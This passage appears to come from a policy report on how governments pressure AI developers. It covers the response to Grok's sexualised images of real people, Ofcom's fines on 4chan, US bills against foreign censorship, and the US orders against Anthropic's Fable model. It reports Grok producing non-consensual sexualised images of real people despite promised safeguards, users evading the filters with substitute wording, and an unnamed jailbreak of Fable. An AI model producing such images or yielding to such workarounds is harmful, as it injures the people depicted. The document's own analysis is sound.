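| 2–3 January | French prosecutors begin looking into the images; Malaysia sends a first notice | None announced |
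| 5 January | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself | None announced |
| 8–9 January | Malaysia sends a second notice; the European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok; British ministers have threatened fines or a block | Only paying users can make images with Grok on X |
| 9 January | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores | None announced |
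| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens an investigation of X | None announced |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation of xAI | No editing of real people into revealing clothes by Grok's account on X, worldwide; further limits where such images are illegal |
| 16–21 January | The Philippines blocks Grok, then agrees to restore it | xAI promises to remove image manipulation, in the Philippines |
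| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | X confirms extra safeguards to Malaysia |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation of X | None announced |
| 1 February | Indonesia begins restoring access, with conditions | X sends Indonesia a written plan of safeguards |
| January, exact dates unknown | Apple rejects updates and threatens to remove the Grok app | xAI revises both apps until Apple accepts them |

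The paywall came within four days of Ofcom's first contact with X, and after senior British ministers had warned that X could face heavy fines or a block (eWeek, *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*). But people could still make pictures in the Grok app without subscribing (Bloomberg, 2026, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*). Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). AI Forensics found that verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change, so the paywall would have removed the other 78% if those accounts had carried on as before and nobody had subscribed to get round it.

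X announced a second, broader change on 14 January. It said Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that the limit applied to "all users, including paid subscribers", TechSpot reported. X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures were illegal, but it did not list those places. xAI promised similar local limits in the Grok app. The announcement came shortly after California's attorney general opened an investigation, according to Channels Television (2026).

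### How the national blocks ended

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each restored access to Grok within about three weeks, mainly on the strength of assurances from X or xAI.

Malaysia warned the companies twice, on 3 and 8 January, before blocking Grok on 11 January, according to The Vibes (2026). It also hired lawyers to start legal proceedings. Officials met representatives of X on 21 January and lifted the block two days later, subject to monitoring. The regulator said it had taken the company's "explanations and initial assurances" into account, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).

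The Philippine telecoms regulator cut off Grok within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). Five days later the country's cybercrime agency announced that access would return because the developer had told the agency that Grok would no longer use "any content manipulation" (Reuters, 2026, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*). The promise covered only the local market, according to The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026).

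Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. It ordered the block on 10 January and began restoring access on 1 February, after X wrote to the communications minister promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for handling incidents. ANTARA, the state news agency, reported that the ministry would continue to check whether X kept its promises and could block Grok again if it did not.

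### Apple's private threat

Apple said nothing in public at the time, but in April NBC News obtained a letter the company had sent to US senators. Apple had found that both X and Grok broke its store's rules and had told the developers to produce a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first revised version because the changes "didn't go far enough", according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

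xAI then submitted new versions of both apps. Apple accepted the X app but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove it. After more changes Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it (9to5Mac, *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*). No comparable account of Google's dealings with xAI is known.

### Why the dates cannot settle the question

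X announced the change on 14 January, five days after the senators' letter, three days after Malaysia's block, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and the same day California opened its own. Supporters of almost any of these measures can therefore credit it with the change. Apple may have as good a claim, but the published accounts of its letter do not date each rejection.

The change may also have begun before X announced it. AI Forensics took a second sample on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half two weeks earlier, so California's investigation can hardly have caused most of the drop. The paywall is also a poor explanation, because it would have reduced the number of images but not the share that were revealing, unless paying users wanted different pictures. AI Forensics concluded that X had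 introduced some safeguards. But users may also have grown bored, as Indicator predicted early on when it said the requests would probably "peter out as the trend dissipates". That would have lowered the share even if X did nothing.

The places where a change applied are better evidence of its cause than its timing. The Philippines blocked Grok two days after X announced its worldwide restriction, and within five days xAI made that country a further promise. An outcry in other countries does not explain a concession to the Philippines alone, so the block probably led to it. This is good evidence that a block can secure a promise, but weaker evidence that the block changed Grok, because no independent test of the promise is known.

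Apple's rules, by contrast, apply in every country, so its threat fits a worldwide change better than a national block does. The link between pressure and change is also clearest in Apple's case, because Apple rejected one version and then received a better one. But this account comes from Apple, which was answering senators who had questioned whether its store kept users safe. Other pressures, including the prospect of lawsuits in the United States, could also have made a worldwide change attractive.

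The episode provides the least evidence about fines, because no regulator is known to have fined X or xAI over the images. It tests only the threat of a fine. The Commission had fined X €120 million for other breaches less than a month before the surge of images began.

xAI's own records could separate these effects. They would show when the company switched on each filter, in which countries, and what its managers wrote about the reasons. Apple's dated correspondence would help too. An outsider could have learned a good deal by sending Grok the same requests every day from several countries, through X, the website and the iPhone and Android apps. If refusals had risen first in Indonesia and Malaysia, the blocks would be the likely cause. A rise only in the iPhone app would suggest Apple. If refusals had stayed level while the number of images fell, the cause would be the paywall or a loss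 of interest.

Nobody is known to have run such a test in early January. The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok, but only until the end of 2026.

### What Grok still did afterwards

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the Grok chatbot just after the January changes. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the difference could be due to chance.

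ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so other developers were using the necessary safeguards. xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

The law may explain part of what the reporters found, because X had promised its strictest limits only where such pictures were illegal. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February, as Ofcom noted.

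In a later and much larger study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou sampled Grok's public replies on X at random times from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about two million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as suspicious, and a person then checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, about 3% of the 50,041, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of those cases, the user claimed to be the person shown.

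The fall from the CCDH's 65% to Fontana and colleagues' 3% greatly exaggerates the improvement. The CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, whatever the user had typed, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. AI Forensics' figures, which fell from about half to under 10%, are a fairer comparison, but they stop in mid-January.

The remaining abuse continued throughout the study. On several days more than 4% of the image conversations were abusive, and on one day slightly more than 6% were. Of the 839 users involved, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Suspending those nine accounts could have removed up to that share without any improvement to Grok's filters.

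In April NBC News reported dozens of recent cases on X, though far fewer than in January. To get past the filters, some users had asked for towels, sports bras or costumes instead of bikinis. X replied that "we strictly prohibit users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes", and listed safeguards such as prompt filters and continuous monitoring. In June WIRED found sexualised videos of famous women on Grok's website. The videos disappeared soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

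The January measures coincided with a large and lasting reduction on X, but they did not bring Grok up to its rivals' standard.

### Ofcom's case and the gap in British law

Ofcom opened its investigation a week after first contacting X. Nine months later, on 14 October, it set aside the duties to protect children, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that some accounts with no age check had been able to reach pornography that X was supposed to keep from them, and that X had fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

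That fix is the clearest change Ofcom has obtained in the case, but it was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case. Ofcom had not published a provisional finding by then, and said it aimed to give another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom has not investigated xAI over the creation of the images, because the Online Safety Act was not written for chatbots. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Other users can see Grok's replies on X, so X has duties about them. A picture that the standalone chatbot makes for one person usually falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the provider must check the user's age but need not prevent the picture. After 6 February, a man who used the Grok app to undress a colleague in a photograph could be committing a crime, but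 Ofcom had no power to investigate the app for making the image.

Ofcom said in February that it was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate the company's age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI that month. The office can examine how Grok was built and how it uses people's photographs, wherever the pictures appear.

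### The Commission's case and the new EU ban

The Commission announced an investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok.

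The Commission may need much longer. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 but did not reach a preliminary finding on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, it would reach a preliminary finding on Grok in the late summer of 2028.

European law also treats Grok on X differently from Grok's own app and website, though experts disagree on how much. AI Forensics holds that the DSA does not cover the app and website, so xAI could keep a harmful feature there after removing it from X. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it as such.

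The ban on AI undressing tools, which took effect on 2 December, avoids this dispute because it applies to AI systems wherever people use them. It covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

According to the text that Jarovsky quotes, a developer breaks the ban if it made the system to produce such images, as the makers of undressing apps do. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The second condition is the one that matters for a general chatbot such as Grok. It makes the developer responsible for weak filters even if its own rules forbid the images, so X's reply to NBC would not be a defence.

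Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the ones it had. Under the ban, the Commission would not have to show that X's yearly risk assessment was inadequate. But the ban still relies on fines, and it would not cover much of what users made in January, because a picture of a woman in a bikini usually shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, 54% of the abusive conversations included a request for a sexualised outfit, and 42% included a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body, sometimes only by opening a shirt. The ban would more clearly cover the full nudity that AI Forensics found users could still produce in January on Grok's own app and website.

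## What a regulator can reach in another country

The EU's ban on undressing tools applies to any system a company offers in Europe, even if the company has no office there. But international lawyers distinguish a country's right to make rules from its power to enforce them, and that power normally ends at its borders unless another government helps. Without that help, a regulator has to find something the developer values inside those borders, such as paying users, a bank account or an employee.

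Few people dispute that limit on enforcement, but there is disagreement about whether a country may make rules for a company based elsewhere and how much that company must do to obey them.

### Who has to obey

Regulators hold that a company must follow the law of any country whose users it serves, just as a foreign carmaker must meet local safety standards. If the location of the servers decided which law applied, a company could put them in the country with the weakest law and serve everyone from there. The UK's Online Safety Act covers a service with a significant number of UK users even if its provider has no presence in the UK. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) points out that the Act has no "country of origin" rule, under which a company would answer only to its home regulator. The French government took the same position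 on the EU's Digital Services Act when the European Commission fined X, calling compliance "not optional but obligatory" (French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025)).

Preston Byrne, a lawyer for the American message board 4chan, argues in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) that a British regulator has no authority over an American who publishes from an American server, because that person is exercising constitutional rights on American soil. He calls the risk assessment that Ofcom demanded from 4chan "a coerced confession", and says Ofcom's age checks would strip users of their right to speak anonymously. He also argues that a foreign regulator's threats discourage lawful speech even if nobody could carry them out.

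Byrne accepts that the UK may block 4chan for people in the UK, so in practice the two sides disagree about who has to restrict access. Ofcom wants the provider to check ages or keep UK users out, while Byrne thinks the UK should do its own blocking and take the blame for it.

Both positions have awkward consequences. 4chan told advertisers that more than 7% of its users were in the UK, according to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). It had over 20 million visitors a month, so it was selling advertisers the attention of about 1.4 million people in the UK. But if every government applied the regulators' rule, a British website with many Russian readers would have to obey Russian censors.

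### 4chan's case against Ofcom

In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content on its site, and later asked about its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not answer. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000, and daily penalties later added £6,000.

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000: £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for gaps in the site's terms of service (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). If 4chan still had no age checks after 1 April, it would owe £500 a day for up to 60 days (Wilkins, 2026, *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*). 4chan refused to pay and told Ofcom it had "not been in the mood for 250 years" to discuss the matter (quoted in Brown, 2026, *4chan Sends Hilarious, Hamster-Filled Reminder*).

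By then 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had asked a federal court in Washington to declare the Act unenforceable against them, in a suit filed in August 2025 (Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability*, 2025). They said Ofcom had violated their rights to free speech and their protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination.

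Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding any of those claims. US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. It makes an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras found that Ofcom had been acting as a regulator. He said the forums wanted to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom", when the law only allowed them to defend themselves.

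In remarks that do not bind later judges, Contreras said that Ofcom would probably have to collect its fines through an American court, since the forums say they have nothing outside the United States. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, as a federal court did in 1995 with a British libel judgment. Contreras added that they do not have to enforce foreign penalties even when those penalties are constitutional.

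The remark about penalties could matter more for AI developers, because it applies whether or not speech is involved. Suppose a US developer with no assets in the UK ignored a British fine for failing to protect its model from theft. Even if the developer had no free-speech defence, Ofcom's lawyers could fail to collect.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". She was speaking conditionally and only about money, so *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) overstates her remark by treating it as surrender. She did not say that the Act no longer applied to 4chan, and Ofcom can still ask a UK court to block the site.

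Dawes also told the committee that four of the sites fined by Ofcom had blocked UK users and three were running unchanged, according to a Guido Fawkes report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026).

Open refusals like 4chan's are rare. By April 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 formal demands for information to businesses with US addresses, and Byrne knows of only four public refusals, all by his own clients. He sees the low number as proof of intimidation, but many of the other recipients may have had UK customers or assets to protect, and answering questions usually takes little effort. Larger companies tend to contest demands within the British system. Meta, X and TikTok argued in court that Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation were too burdensome, and lost (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

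### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Contreras noted that Congress could let Americans sue foreign governments if it wished. Two bills in the House of Representatives would do so.

| | GRANITE Act | HOMEFRONT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and date | Michael Rulli, 27 August 2026 | Warren Davidson, 8 September 2026 |
| Effect on foreign orders | US courts may not enforce orders under foreign censorship laws | The same, unless the US Constitution would not have protected the conduct |
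| What an American could win by suing | A declaration that the order is unenforceable | A declaration, an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 |
| Other provisions | None of the three listed for HOMEFRONT | No official help for foreign censors, no extradition, and extra protection for websites that host users' posts |
| Status | In the House Judiciary Committee, with a Senate version | In the House Judiciary Committee |

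Both bills build on a 2010 law that stopped US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fail American free-speech standards. Congress passed that law unanimously, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). The institute praised the GRANITE Act for offering only a court declaration, arguing that fixed damages invite people to sue for the money.

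The ban on enforcement would mostly confirm what American judges already do. The right to sue would be new, but its effect is uncertain. If each of the 197 demands had led to a $25,000 award, Ofcom would owe about $4.9 million. But HOMEFRONT's definition seems to cover only foreign court orders. Byrne (2026), in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, suggests adding foreign governments to clearly cover regulators like Ofcom. He also expects a major legal fight over whether plaintiffs who win could seize a foreign government's property in the United States.

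Neither bill would do much to protect a company's assets abroad. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *GRANITE ACT* that the big social networks have European subsidiaries, and that European courts could still enforce decisions against those. Byrne argues that American payment firms and networks could also use the GRANITE Act to resist foreign orders to drop a customer. But a payment firm with millions of British cardholders would probably obey a British court whatever an American court declared.

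The bills would protect AI developers from some foreign rules more than others. An order to stop a chatbot from criticising a politician would look like censorship to an American judge, while a duty to guard a model's files against theft probably would not. Demands for risk reports are harder to classify, because the GRANITE Act also covers forced disclosures that would discourage speech.

A third bill, the No Censors on Our Shores Act, would target regulators personally. It would bar foreign officials who took part in censoring Americans from entering the United States, and let the government deport those already there. The bill has been ready for a vote in the full House since April (Byrne, 2026, *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker*).

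### The US government's support for X

X's case differs from 4chan's because X has a European subsidiary and many European users. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to the EU's General Court to support X's attempt to overturn its €120 million fine. The department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

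The department also argued that the Commission ignored the legal separation between companies by pursuing Musk and other businesses of his as well as X, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. To take part in the case, the department has to show that the United States has an interest in the result.

The Commission replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right", and that it had plenty of evidence. It also said the case had nothing to do with nationality, and it regards this as a reason to reject the American application. The court is not known to have ruled on the application.

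The argument about company structure could affect AI enforcement more than the fine. If the court accepted it, a developer could keep almost nothing in its European subsidiary and hold its money and models elsewhere.

### Four developers and one middle-sized country

The table compares what a country with a sizeable market but no advanced chip industry could control if the US laboratory had an office there.

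| | Large US laboratory | Anonymous operator of an image app | Foreign laboratory that releases open-weight models | Group whose owner has other regulated businesses there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes, by blocking | Most of them, until copies appear | Only those who use the laboratory's own service | Yes, by blocking |
| Assets | Local accounts and payments from customers | None it can find | Few or none | Also those of the other businesses, if the law allows |
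| Staff | Local employees, but rarely the decision-makers | Nobody it can identify | Nobody, unless they visit | Local employees of all the businesses |
| Suppliers | Those that serve the local market | Internet providers, app stores and payment firms | Local companies that host the model | Those the group does not own |
| Compute | Only data centres in the country | Usually none | Only local machines that run copies | Only data centres in the country |
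| Measures that remain | Fines, blocking, limits on local sales, penalties for local managers | Blocking, removal from app stores, cutting off payments | Rules for local hosts and business users, blocking the laboratory's own service | The same as for the US laboratory, plus pressure on the other businesses |

The US laboratory can respond to a fine by leaving the country. Suppose the country provides 4% of the developer's $50 billion turnover, and 30% of that revenue is profit. Leaving would cost the developer $600 million a year. A fine of $5 billion, the most that a law like the UK's would allow, equals more than eight years of that profit. Unless the country could seize large assets, the developer might do better to close its office and not pay.

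The anonymous operator has no office to close, so a regulator would do better to go straight to the firms that deliver the app.

The country can regulate the hospitals, banks and cloud companies that use the open-weight laboratory's models, because these organizations are local, but it can't regulate people who run downloaded copies at home.

A regulator has the most to work with when the developer belongs to a group with other businesses in the country, as Brazil showed when it froze Starlink's accounts over fines owed by X. Many countries also require the owners of banks or broadcasters to be fit and proper, and could treat an unpaid fine as a reason to doubt that they are. But customers of the other businesses would suffer for a breach they had no part in, and X's appeal may limit how far European regulators can treat a group as a single entity.

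### What only a few governments can do

The middle-sized country could not stop any of these developers from training a new model abroad. A developer's home government could pass a law to stop the training, seize the developer's main assets, remove an owner's voting control or arrest managers who live there. A country that hosts the data centre could cut the centre's power, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

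Governments that control the supply of chips also have power over developers, but not all of them can use it against a single developer. The United States could order Nvidia to refuse a particular customer. Taiwan could stop TSMC from making chips that a developer designed itself, but would need Nvidia's help to cut off a developer that buys from Nvidia. The Netherlands could restrict sales of ASML's machines, but this would slow chip factories years later and affect everyone those factories supply.

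The United States is both the home government of American laboratories and the government whose control over chips is most useful for enforcement. If it takes an American company's side, as it has with X, other countries' main leverage is access to their own markets. The United States can restrict a Chinese laboratory's access to chips, but only China can directly order the laboratory not to publish a model.

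### What countries could add by acting together

EU countries already act jointly. A Commission fine is enforceable in every member state, so a company cannot escape it by moving its money from France to Spain. The UK has no comparable arrangement with most of the world. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which both the UK and the EU have joined, covers civil and commercial cases but excludes administrative matters, so it probably does not help regulators collect fines. A treaty that covered these fines would make it less useful for a developer to leave a country, because regulators could still collect the fine in the next one. Police in different countries could also help each other identify anonymous operators.

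Joint blocks would make up for the small size of each market. Suppose each country provides 4% of the developer's $50 billion of revenue and 4% of its $10 billion gain. A year-long block in one country removes $2.4 billion, much less than the gain, but blocks in five countries remove $12 billion. Those totals include all the lost revenue. If only 30% of it would have been profit, each country removes $1 billion, and the group needs more than ten members to exceed the gain.

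One country may still get what it wants by acting alone, as the Philippines did with xAI. Joint action is more useful when the danger crosses borders.

Even a large group of countries would struggle to enforce rules on an owner who mainly wants to build the most powerful model, because he could do without their customers as long as he had money and chips. The group would need the developer's home government, or enough of the chip supply chain, to join.

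## Whether governments will use their strongest powers, and use them fairly

A developer's home government can usually reach its assets, managers and data centres, but it may choose not to act. Some critics expect governments to back down whenever a severe measure would hurt a large company or its users. Others expect officials to use such measures too quickly and against companies they dislike. Both groups can point to recent American cases.

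### Why an empty threat does not deter

In the earlier example, a year-long block in the EU would cost the developer $15 billion, and breaking the rule could gain it $10 billion. The threat of a block therefore deters the developer only if it thinks the chance that the EU will go through with it is above two thirds. If the developer puts that chance at only 10%, its expected loss is $1.5 billion, no more than the maximum fine.

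A developer has reason to doubt a government's threat to block its service. A block is easy to threaten, but carrying it out hurts the users and businesses that depend on the service, and cannot undo the breach. A government will therefore often settle for a fine unless it also cares whether other companies will believe its future threats. Blocking a larger company does more harm, so the threat is least believable against the developers that matter most. European regulators must also expect the US government to take an American company's side, as it has with X.

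The risk of losing in court also makes regulators cautious. Figueiredo reported that Ofcom's "high bar" for blocking X over Grok was meant to avoid a legal challenge. This is sensible, because losing its first case would weaken Ofcom's threats against other companies. But X could also infer from it that a block was unlikely to come soon.

### HSBC and the fear of destroying a company

The US Justice Department's treatment of HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, is a well-known example of a government not using its strongest powers. HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business, and that it had handled payments that broke US sanctions. In December 2012 the department agreed to defer prosecution for five years. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of its pre-tax profit, and accepted an outside monitor.

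HSBC could have lost its US banking licence if convicted. Republican staff of a House committee reported in 2016 that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting the bank, but the department's leaders had decided against it. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had warned American officials that charges could destabilise the financial system. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute.

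Prosecutors also remembered Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that a jury convicted in 2002 of obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Gabriel Markoff tested whether this was typical in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013). He traced 54 publicly traded companies that US courts had convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of its conviction.

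The result suggests that prosecutors were too afraid of destroying companies by charging them, but it does not prove that they could safely have charged HSBC. They probably charged companies they expected to survive, and many of those companies negotiated guilty pleas that protected their business. Even if the 54 companies had been chosen at random, finding no failures among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

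A conviction is less likely to destroy an AI developer than a bank, because the developer has no licence to lose. A developer might still avoid conviction, as HSBC did, if hospitals, banks and the armed forces came to depend on its models.

### The law against TikTok

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would owe up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had about 170 million of them, so the maximum was around $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

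TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Service resumed about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to penalise the companies that supported the app. On 20 January, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still did not restore the app to their stores until 13 February, when they had written assurances from the attorney general.

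Trump postponed enforcement four more times, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company, and Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15% each.

The threat to suppliers worked while they believed it. Apple and Google obeyed at once and needed more than a promise on social media before they changed course. ByteDance eventually gave up control, so the law had some effect even without enforcement. But the president, who credited the app with helping him win young voters, did not enforce the law, even though Congress had set a fixed deadline and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it.

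### The order that took Fable offline

The same administration moved much faster against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations, but adds safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass those safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and the government learned of it.

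Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the licence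 requirement the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any military-intelligence use. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

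A more basic problem is that answering a foreigner's question may not count as an export, because the user never receives the model's files. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. A company that used Fable sued on 23 June, but no court is known to have decided whether such answers are exports.

### The arguments over the order

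David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). IAPP reported that a senior official called export controls "a last resort". Officials also worried that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

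Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

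Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish the evaluation that could have settled the matter. Also, a jailbreak that is harmless in a weak model could be dangerous in a stronger one, so the fact that other models found the same few flaws does not prove Fable was safe.

Outside criticism focused on the process. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) complained of "zero due process" and noted that some investors who had attacked President Biden's much milder AI order now defended this one. More than 100 security researchers objected that the shutdown was obstructing their work on defences. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the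 name of whoever would decide.

On 26 June the department let around 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on the release of future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) says the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

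The order stopped the models within hours and led to these commitments in 18 days, while the Commission took 31 months to reach an accepted plan with X. The developer with $50 billion of turnover would lose about $2.5 billion if all its sales stopped for 18 days, which is more than the EU's maximum fine. Anthropic lost less because it kept selling its other models.

Much of the speed came from Anthropic obeying an order of doubtful legality instead of fighting it in court. A foreign laboratory might have ignored it. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow its voluntary process for new models, and the June order makes that threat believable.

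### The Pentagon's label

In February the Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to drop the two limits. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business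 with it, even business unrelated to defence.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. The company had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other. The table draws on the California order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
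|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not describe Anthropic | Any control over how the product works, whatever the motive |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, because there was no emergency | Harmless, because Anthropic later replied and failed to change the decision |
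| Free speech | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Narrower measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" |

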